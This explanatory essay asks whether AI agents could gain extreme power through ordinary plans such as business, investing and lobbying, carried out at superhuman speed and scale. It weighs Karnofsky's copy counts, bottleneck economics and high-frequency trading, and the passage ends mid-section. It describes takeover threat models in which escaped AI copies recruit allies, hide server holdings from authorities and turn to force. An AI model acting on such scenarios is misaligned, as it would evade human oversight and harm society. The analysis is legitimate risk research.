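# Ordinary human plans executed by AI agents at superhuman speed, scale and persistence

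## The claim that ordinary plans are enough

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that AI agents could gain extreme power by ordinary means, such as founding companies, investing, recruiting allies and lobbying governments. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank card. Extreme power means enough control over resources or institutions that the rest of society could not stop or reverse the decisions of whoever holds it. A plan counts as ordinary if people already use similar plans to gain money or influence, so it needs no new science or unknown strategy. Ordinary plans can be illegal, as with fraud and blackmail.

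On this view, the difference lies in how the agents carry out the plan. Anyone with the hardware can run many copies of a model at once, each on its own task. The copies can work faster than people, and they do not sleep or retire. The claim covers agents that serve an ambitious principal (the person or organisation they act for) and agents that have escaped their principal's control and pursue their own aims.

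Older stories of AI takeover relied on technological breakthroughs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this literature, imagined a system that improves its own design, hacks software across the world and develops weapons cheap and strong enough to overpower human armies. Other writers had the AI win through nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. A sceptic can reject such stories by doubting that the weapon is possible or that anyone could build it without decades in a laboratory. That objection doesn't apply to ordinary plans, because nobody doubts that companies make money or that lobbying sometimes works. Sceptics can still dispute how much an AI could achieve by these means.

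### Karnofsky's copy count

The best-known argument that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman cleverness comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he asked only whether AI systems could succeed if they turned on people, and set aside why they would. He assumed a model, arriving around 2036, that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

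Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing such a model would need. He assumed that training the model would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same computing could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

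In this calculation, the number of copies depends only on the ratio of training cost to running cost. Karnofsky's running cost was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate; with her figure and the same training cost, the count drops to about 30 million. However, he also chose a training cost from the lower part of her range, and he noted that her central assumptions together would give more copies than his. The calculation doesn't account for the copies' longer working hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so 300 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

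In this argument, AI copies with human skills can earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies, while some of them look for ways to run the same model on less computing power. Karnofsky thought the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need property that nobody can easily shut down. The steps Karnofsky proposed for getting it are mostly familiar. The copies win human allies with money, promises or threats, and the allies rent servers and acquire land in their own names, which makes it hard for the authorities to notice. He also considered a world where people run only a few such systems. There, one AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a handful of people and starts earning money. From outside, the operation might look like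 a group renting machines for quantitative finance.

The end of the story is less familiar. Once the copies have used money and allies to secure a safe base, they turn to force by building robots and military equipment, taking over other people's computer systems or developing biological weapons. The claim that ordinary plans are enough is therefore stronger than what Karnofsky tried to establish. Its defenders have to show that wealth, staff and political influence can put an actor beyond everyone else's reach without the actor eventually needing a new weapon.

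### Objections to the argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to expect far fewer copies. Developers had begun to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each task, which raises the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only one per cent as many copies, and Karnofsky's 300 million becomes 3 million. Ord added that the first human-level systems might cost more than the human labour they match, in which case there would at first be no profit to spend on further copies.

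Falling prices have weakened this objection. *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost handicap would disappear in less than two years. But the handicap can return with each more capable model, so Ord's point is strongest in the first months after a new level of ability appears, when a head start would also be worth most.

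Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips can be made. It calculates how many processors that memory allows and multiplies by the number of agents each processor can run. The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. Working without a break, they would match the hours of roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It divided the number of tokens (fragments of words) that models process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading,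 thinking and writing.

So Karnofsky's order of magnitude no longer looks far-fetched, and it may be reached years before the date he gave. But the new counts assume that every chip runs agents, and they measure hours of work without adjusting for quality. They also combine hardware that belongs to many owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025.

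Ownership matters because the number of copies matters little unless they act together. Karnofsky answered the objection that rival AI systems would hold each other in check by saying that the right comparison is between all AIs and all humans. This answer works only if the AIs are willing to coordinate against people, which he had assumed. A hundred million agents that keep serving competing principals are not a single actor, just as a continent's workforce is not. Critics of the post have also doubted that anyone could put so many new workers to use within a year. Office staff need managers and a sensible order of work, and much of what they invent still has to pass through factories, trials and regulators. Extra copies also bring diminishing returns.

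The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no person has ever taken over the world. Most people do not want to, and those who do find the effort exhausting and the risks frightening, and can die in a car accident. Other people spot the same opportunities, and when someone gets too far ahead, the rest combine to pull them back, for instance through taxes. Several of these obstacles weaken for a system that does not tire and can copy itself, but competition does not. A human-level AI could start an online business as easily as anyone, but it would struggle to earn more than the average because other systems of similar ability would be taking the same opportunities.

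This objection is stronger against the ordinary-plan claim than against the older stories. The first owner of an unheard-of weapon has no competitors, but an ordinary plan is by definition one that others know, so anyone who follows one, such as the founder of a company, faces plenty of competition.

A reader's comment beneath *How dangerous is human-level AI?* offers a toy model of humans' record at seizing power, in which a would-be ruler faces a thousand obstacles and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending the attempt. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 23,000 tries, and the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is roughly 4 per cent. If backups and patience cut the risk at each obstacle to 0.1 per cent, a single attempt succeeds more than a third of the time. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why persistence could matter more than the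 number of attempts when a plan faces many small risks. The result depends heavily on whether agents really would fail less often at each step.

### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a system could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that it does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts, and that its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the encyclopaedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

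The exotic routes mostly depend on AI that thinks better than humans, which Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. The claim that ordinary plans are enough relies instead on the agents' speed, number and persistence, though Bostrom does not list persistence as a separate form of superintelligence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that combines all three. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every tool available to a person working online, and carries out tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, which absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine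 being the security adviser of a state that has just learned of 50 million such people, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

Amodei's and Karnofsky's copies would do a similar amount of thinking in total. The owner of a fixed stock of chips can roughly trade the number of copies for speed, so hardware that runs 300 million copies at human pace could instead run 3 million at a hundred times that pace, each doing a year of human thinking in under four days. Other forecasts combine number and speed differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. The survey *Counting AGIs* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, followed soon afterwards by a tenfold gain in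 speed.

Amodei qualified his figure by saying that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the copies use, may slow them down. For example, a copy that does a year's thinking in three days would still have to wait as long as a person for a reply to a letter.

Amodei concludes that such a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world, either militarily or through influence and control. He lists cyber operations, research, relationship building and statecraft among the things it could do. He doubts that the geniuses would need bodies, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This only partly supports the claim that ordinary plans are enough, because his geniuses are far more capable than any living person, and he does not say how the same number of merely competent copies would fare.

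### Why human-looking plans offer limited comfort

AI models learn first from human writing. People have long disagreed about whether this makes them safer, and the ordinary-plan claim is an unusual position in that debate.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the pessimistic view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some extremely hard goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software). He argued that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving such a goal usually takes knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. A plan is also likelier to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both. He therefore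 wrote that the danger is "in the task itself". He thought people find this odd because the impressive plans they know come from other people, who share most of their values and ways of thinking. He did not expect training on human text to help, because a system can become good at predicting humans without being like one inside.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on this subject, replied in January 2026 that something must always choose the plan. Let *P* be the set of possible plans and *f* the rule by which an AI picks one. Bensinger's conclusion fits a rule that looks at nothing except success:

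*f*(*P*) = the plan *p* in *P* with the highest probability of success.

A different rule is to discard the harmful plans first and then choose the most promising of the rest. This lowers the chance of success, and the reduction is called the "alignment tax". The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether an AI would accept it depends on how the AI selects plans. The danger does lie in the task if no safe plan exists, but it lies entirely in the selection if safe plans are easy to find.

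Turner also distinguished two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most *goals* an AI might have would give it reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Success-conditioned convergence, Turner's term, is the thesis that most *plans* that achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger had argued for success-conditioned convergence but called it instrumental convergence. Even success-conditioned convergence requires a rule for weighting plans, and weighting them by length already assumes something about how an AI finds them.

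A defender of Bensinger can answer that counting plans is still informative. When gas fills two connected boxes, almost no arrangement of its particles leaves one box empty, so an observer can predict that both will stay full without studying how anyone shuts the door between them. Similarly, perhaps most programs that achieve something very hard are dangerous. Turner left room for a version of this argument, in which training hard for success tends to produce AIs that select dangerous plans, but that is a conjecture about training and needs its own evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about the thesis on goals, arguing that the case for AI seeking power rests on a strong form of the thesis that none of the leading defences establishes.

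There is some reason to expect AI agents to make plans that look human. Amodei reports that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from their initial training on human text, and that later training seems mainly to select among these. If he is right, an agent told to make its principal rich will probably use the methods people have used to get rich.

Those who hold the ordinary-plan claim can accept all of this, because Bensinger and Turner argued about which plan an AI would choose, while the ordinary-plan claim concerns what happens after the choice. For example, a person who spends twenty years buying up small suppliers in one industry and then lobbying for rules that favour large ones may end up wealthy and locally powerful. But he has only one working life, his managers leave to start rival firms, and competitors and officials have years to react. If ten thousand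 copies of an AI follow the same plan in every industry at once, the outcome may be very different. Thorstad's criticism does not affect this form of the claim, because the AI does not need its own drive to power if a principal can order it to follow the plan.

### Four premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true.

1. **Human-like plans include routes to power.** Among the plans that a model learns from human writing are some that lead to extreme power when an agent carries them far enough.
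2. **Agents can carry them out.** They can run a business, win people over or conduct a campaign for months, with real money and real counterparties, which is harder than describing how to do it.
3. **The results grow enough with speed, copies and persistence.** The gains have to outpace those of rivals, who will have agents too.
4. **Existing limits do not hold.** Identity checks at banks, company law, antitrust cases, disclosure rules and plain political resistance all fail to stop the growth in time.

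History supports the first premise up to a point. People have used ordinary plans to become billionaires and heads of state, but nobody has used them to gain a position that the rest of the world combined could not undo. A second commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that there is no existing office of world dictator to take over, and that the empires that came closest took millions of people centuries to build. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking also treats going from large influence to control over others as a separate step.

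The claim requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a 41 per cent chance. The last two premises also depend on each other, because many limits work by taking effect before an actor has grown too large. Suppose a competition authority needs two years to bring a case. By then, a company that doubles in size every two years will be twice as big, and one that doubles every six months will be sixteen times as big.

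## How much speed helps when other people must respond

Amodei's caveat about response times implies that an agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a person will not finish most plans a hundred times sooner. A step in a plan, such as an inspector's visit, is a serial bottleneck if the next step cannot start until it finishes and extra speed or labour elsewhere cannot shorten it.

Computer engineers have a formula for this. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, doubted that adding processors would speed up programs very much, since some parts of a program have to run in order. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. Let *p* be the share of that time spent on work that an agent can speed up, and *s* the factor by which the agent speeds it up. The rest of the project still takes 1 − *p*, while the faster work now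 takes *p*/*s*. So

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A founder might need a year to get a firm running. If thinking and writing take up 30 per cent of that year, an agent that does them 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.4 times faster, cutting it to about 257 days. If they take up 90 per cent, the process is about 9 times faster and takes 40 days, nearly all of them spent waiting. Even an infinitely fast agent could speed up the process by no more than 1.43 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

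| Share of time the agent can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Whether an agent works at 10 or 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives, therefore matters very little to the first founder but a lot to somebody whose work is 99 per cent thinking. The shares are illustrative, and the real ones vary a lot between businesses. An online shop for digital designs could open in an afternoon. A restaurant needs premises, a kitchen and a health inspection, and a maker of medical devices may need years of trials.

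The remaining time has several causes. People answer messages during working hours, often after asking a colleague. Permit offices work through a queue, and some must leave time for objections. Goods spend weeks on ships, courts are slow, and a drug trial lasts at least as long as the drug takes to show its effects. Trust can take the longest to establish. If a lender wants three years of accounts, a business must trade for three years to produce them, so an agent's advantage here comes from patience rather than speed.

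An agent can speed up only its own side of a negotiation. If each side normally takes two days to answer the other, an agent that answers at once can at best halve the length of the talks.

### Work that waits on almost nobody

Some large projects need hardly any replies from outside. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one from May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude did this in 11 days, with about 64 running at peak. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the new version, two looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

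The copies could work this fast because they could find out within minutes whether the code was right. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the copies divided these among themselves. Bun also had tests that made more than a million checks and worked for either language. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By his estimate, the copies were 33 times as fast in elapsed time, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

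Even this project had slow steps. The copies committed almost 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, counting rewrites, and they spent most of the remaining time making the code work. Some tests took more than a minute, one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space several times.

Releasing the code also took much longer than writing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new version on 17 June. On 8 July other users could still get it only as a test release, after eleven rounds of security review and fixes for 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced. If a human team had needed the same eight weeks of checking after its year of writing, it would have taken about 420 days to get as far as the agents' version got in 66. The agents would then have been 33 times as fast at writing but only about six times as fast overall. Willison (2026),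 a programmer who blogs about AI tools, pointed out that Sumner's promised article about the rewrite took much longer to appear than the rewrite itself.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was similar in size but took longer. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that more than 800,000 lines took about 14.5 weeks. The team split the work into 128 changes with human review and kept releasing the product throughout. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub, who directed most of the work himself, wrote that a rewrite of this size had not been affordable before agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), he estimated that it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.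 By that estimate, the rewrite was finished about four to seven times faster. The team could probably have gone faster still by stopping releases and switching everything over at once, but that would have shifted more of the risk to its users.

Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product, which is what a founder is usually building, has no such specification. Its makers have to learn what customers want, often by trial and error, so their schedule depends partly on how quickly other people respond.

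When an AI agent writes code quickly, human review can become the slow step. The team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, used a coding agent for ten months. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the agent proposed 878 changes, the team accepted 535, and the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. The reviewers had reason to be careful because, by Microsoft's count, more than seven million developers use .NET each month.

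Sumner avoided that bottleneck by having copies review each other's work. He read much of the code himself, but mostly he checked that the reviewing copies were catching real errors. An owner who accepts the risk can change their own review process this way without asking anyone, but changing another organisation's approval process requires that organisation's agreement.

### Whether the bottlenecks last

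Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

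Their argument is about society as a whole, and a single ambitious actor has more freedom. A hospital has to wait for slow clinical trials, but an agent that only wants to make money can choose the businesses with the fewest permits and the quickest customers. At first, such an agent would therefore face shorter waits than the average in the economy. But these businesses are open to everybody, and an agent seeking extreme power would eventually have to move beyond them to get land, factories, large loans or the consent of officials.

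One reply to the bottleneck argument is that people redesign slow steps once the delays matter enough. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, calling the discovery of a bottleneck "only the *starting point*" and asking whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing, and how regulators might change their procedures. Higher stakes make such changes more likely, since a month's delay to a drug matters more when a thousand others are waiting behind it. Still, somebody with authority has to approve the new procedure, and rivals can usually use it too.

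Another reply is that the people on the other side will have agents of their own. Suppose that in the first founder's year, 30 per cent of the time goes on thinking and writing, 40 per cent on waiting for suppliers and customers, and 30 per cent on permits and deliveries. If the suppliers and customers let agents answer for them, also a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up rises from 1.4 to about 3.3. Financial markets already work like this, with computers trading against each other in fractions of a second. Elsewhere, firms would have to let their agents agree to contracts without a manager's signature, which many will be slow to allow for large sums. If everybody's agents are fast, speed no longer gives anyone an edge over rivals, although all of them may still act faster than officials who work at the old pace.

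The reply that best supports the ordinary-plan claim is that agents can run many slow steps at once without speeding any of them up. This has a precedent in computing. Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In the programs tested, 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work had to run in order. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up of such programs to about 110 to 200 times. Gustafson and his colleagues achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times by running larger simulations as they used more processors. The part that could run in parallel grew, while the part that had to run in order stayed about the same. He argued that, in practice, people with powerful computers decide how long they are willing to wait and take on a bigger problem in that time.

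An agent with many copies could run many business projects at once. Opening one restaurant may take nine months however fast the owner thinks, but an owner with enough money and staff can open a thousand in that time. Within a single project, the agent can prepare every application on the first day and let the waits overlap. Three independent steps of 60, 90 and 100 days take 250 days in sequence but only 100 if they run at the same time. While it waits, the agent can also prepare an answer to each likely reply, so that a refusal delays it by hours rather than weeks.

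Amdahl's law still limits how soon the first restaurant opens. It also applies to any chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, such as when a bank requires a company to be registered before it opens an account, or when the second round of investment has to come from the profits of the first. Running slow processes in parallel works best when they depend on different people who do not share information with each other. A thousand applications to one licensing office will lengthen the queue and probably attract attention.

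### Bottlenecks in models of economic growth

Economists have studied a similar problem for whole economies: if AI does most tasks cheaply, how far do the remaining ones hold back growth? Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year. For the case where AI automates only part of the work, they used a standard model in which production needs many different tasks. Let *f* be the share of tasks that nobody can automate cheaply. Let *ρ*, a negative number, describe how badly one task substitutes for another, with more negative values meaning worse substitutes. If the supply of every automated task becomes practically unlimited, output rises by a factor of

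*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

With a tenth of tasks left over and *ρ* = −1, output rises a hundredfold. With a quarter left over and *ρ* = −2, it rises eightfold. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, the formula approaches 1/*f*, the upper limit in Amdahl's law. Economies usually exceed that limit because people use more of what has become cheap and less of what is still scarce.

These figures assume that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks. Without that movement, the formula in the review becomes *f*^(1/*ρ*), and the hundredfold gain falls to tenfold and the eightfold gain to twofold. A single firm is closer to this second case, since it can't send its spare staff to clear the planning office's backlog. The figures also assume an unlimited supply of AI input, which is generous. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at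 most tenfold even under full automation.

Later papers disagree about how long the remaining tasks would hold growth back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human checking as the last "weak link", which would restrain growth even if AI did 99 per cent of the execution. But by Amdahl's law, the remaining 1 per cent would still allow up to a hundredfold speed-up, so the argument is stronger against limitless growth than against a few years of very fast growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) compares two models. In Jones and Tonetti's, human labour improves slowly and slows everything that depends on it, while in Davidson and colleagues', growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

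The same disagreement appears in research on whether AI could speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that human labour, computing power or data can each become a bottleneck, depending on how well the other inputs can replace it. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth slows if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks take up more and more of the cost. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, again provided that automation advances quickly. Both sides accept that tasks not yet automated hold back the rest, but they disagree about how fast those tasks will be automated.

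Better models will not remove every remaining delay. A waiting period set by law, for example, stays the same length however clever the applicant is. Erdil and Besiroglu considered such rules as an objection to explosive growth, but thought regulation was unlikely to block it because evading or repealing the rules would be so profitable. They pointed to England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. They also argued that if intelligence turns out to be very good at getting around one bottleneck, it will probably be good at getting around others. They gave explosive growth this century about even odds, assuming AI that can do nearly all work.

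Someone forecasting a century ahead can ignore a five-year delay, but five years may decide the outcome of a plan that other people would stop if they noticed it in time.

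## High-frequency trading: ordinary trades at machine speed

On a modern stock exchange, computers match one trader's order with another's almost at once, and the trade binds both sides. Firms have competed on speed for about two decades. Because exchanges record every message, researchers can measure fairly precisely how much firms have earned by being faster.

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell, reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. The main strategies are older than computers. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. An arbitrageur finds two things that ought to cost the same, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people did most of this work on trading floors and by telephone.

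### One trade, step by step

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade on exchanges in the New York area. Both follow the same index, so their prices should move together.

Suppose a market maker in New York is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $500.01 each when the futures price in Chicago jumps, raising the value of a fund share to $500.05. The offer is now out of date, or "stale". Several firms notice at almost the same moment and send orders to buy the 1,000 shares, while the market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

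The firm whose order arrives first buys all 1,000 shares for four cents a share less than they are worth. It can sell futures in Chicago to lock in a gain of about $40 before costs, and the market maker bears the loss. A second firm whose order arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) later gets only a notice that the order failed, and earns nothing even though it reacted thousands of times faster than any human could.

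Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and the reaction to it. All the firms in the example saw the same public price, so none had secret information or a better forecast.

Budish and his co-authors found that such openings between the two securities typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Competition had made the traders faster, but the openings did not become rarer, and the profit from each stayed about the same. This one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

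The firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a new fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area, at a cost of around $300 million. It cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster, and the cable no longer gave its users a lead.

### Who wins the races

Ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used all 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. These included the failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

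They counted 537 races a day for an average company among the largest 100, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. These races made up about a fifth of all trading in those 100 companies, yet the average one was worth only about £2. In roughly 20 per cent of races, the winner would have lost money if it had valued the trade one second later.

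Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They entered so many that they also accounted for 87 per cent of the losses. About 4 per cent of the time, small random delays in the exchange's machines caused it to process the winner's message first, although the loser's had arrived slightly earlier.

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) found that a firm's speed rank among high-frequency traders, rather than its absolute speed, explained its revenue. The study measured how quickly 16 high-frequency firms could react when trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The five fastest firms earned substantially more than the rest, and the single fastest did especially well.

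Slower firms might be worse at trading for reasons other than speed. To check this, Baron and his co-authors studied two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its building. Firms that moved up the speed ranking traded more successfully afterwards.

The fastest firms made more money because they caught more opportunities, not because they earned more per krona traded, so their programs were apparently no better at evaluating prices than anyone else's. Newcomers tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner, and revenue was as concentrated at the end of the five years as at the start.

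### What the lead is worth

Total profits from these races depend on how much other people trade. In London, race profits came to about 0.42 basis points of trading volume, or £4,200 for every £100 million traded. Daily volume explained about 81 per cent of the variation in daily profits. Aquilina and colleagues used the ratio of profits to volume to estimate that firms compete for about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Futures, bonds and currencies would add to this.

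A newcomer that won every race could take all the profit, but it could not increase the total much. Even if it ran a million copies of its trading program, each large London share would still have only one race a minute.

The contestants also use up part of the prize in competing for it. In a simple version of the model by Budish and his co-authors, *N* equally fast firms share a yearly prize *V*, and each pays *c* a year to stay fast. Each firm expects to win one race in *N*, so its yearly profit is

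*V*/*N* − *c*.

New firms join as long as this is above zero. They stop when *N* = *V*/*c*, when the firms together spend *N* × *c* = *V*, the entire prize. For instance, if the prize is $75 million and staying fast costs each firm $15 million, five firms enter and none makes a profit.

Real firms differ in speed, and the fastest seem to do better than this model predicts. Baron and colleagues examined the accounts that five trading firms had filed with regulators and found no sign that higher revenue came with higher technology or operating costs. A firm that stays among the fastest can apparently keep much of its revenue, while slower firms still have to pay for their equipment.

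An AI agent's advantage over people would matter little here, because its opponents are other machines. A large language model takes at least a good part of a second to answer, and by then the race is long over, so the agent would have to write fast programs rather than compete directly. It might still help its principal by designing better trading software, but rivals can use agents for the same job.

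### The largest firms' revenues

Some trading firms are much larger than they would be if speed were their whole business. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that Jane Street, a New York trading firm with about 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025. That is about $11 million per employee, and 11 per cent more than the bank JPMorgan Chase earned from trading. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) reports that non-bank trading firms had combined revenues of $114 billion that year, up 45 per cent.

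Hedgeweek also reported that two of Jane Street's rivals, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, each had revenue of a little over $12 billion in 2025. Hudson River nearly matched that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, with trading revenue of $11.4 billion, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). These firms do not spend all of their revenue on competing. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) put Citadel Securities' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at about $6.5 billion, more than half its revenue.

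These figures partly support the ordinary-plan claim. A few thousand people with good software can use familiar strategies to earn more from trading than the largest banks do, and several such firms have kept growing for years. But speed can account for only a small part of this revenue. The estimated total to be made from latency arbitrage in all the world's shares is about an eighth of Jane Street's 2025 revenue. Market making brings in more than latency arbitrage, and Bloomberg notes that Jane Street's profits also rose because its stakes in private companies gained value. Hedgeweek reports that growth across the industry was strongest where firms traded and invested their own money.

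That kind of income carries ordinary investment risk. Sen (2026) reported that Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026 through its exposure to Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast 100 million human-equivalents, founded the fund. It had to sell most of its holdings after AI shares fell sharply. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), drawing on an internal memo, reported that Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI, and that much of the loss came from positions that had done very well in the previous quarter.

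Even so, Jane Street's revenue for the year to mid-August was above $40 billion, more than in all of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), a partner told staff that the firm had closed much of the risk in the areas where it lost money and had also cut back elsewhere. The firm could absorb such a loss because it had a lot of capital, and fast computers would not have prevented the loss.

Jane Street is still far from extreme power. Its revenue in 2025 was a little over 0.1 per cent of US GDP, and it depends on exchanges, lenders and regulators that can refuse to deal with it.

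### When fast programs go wrong

Speed also makes mistakes more expensive, as Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, discovered on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installing new software on Knight's eight order-routing servers missed one. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on a forgotten program that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

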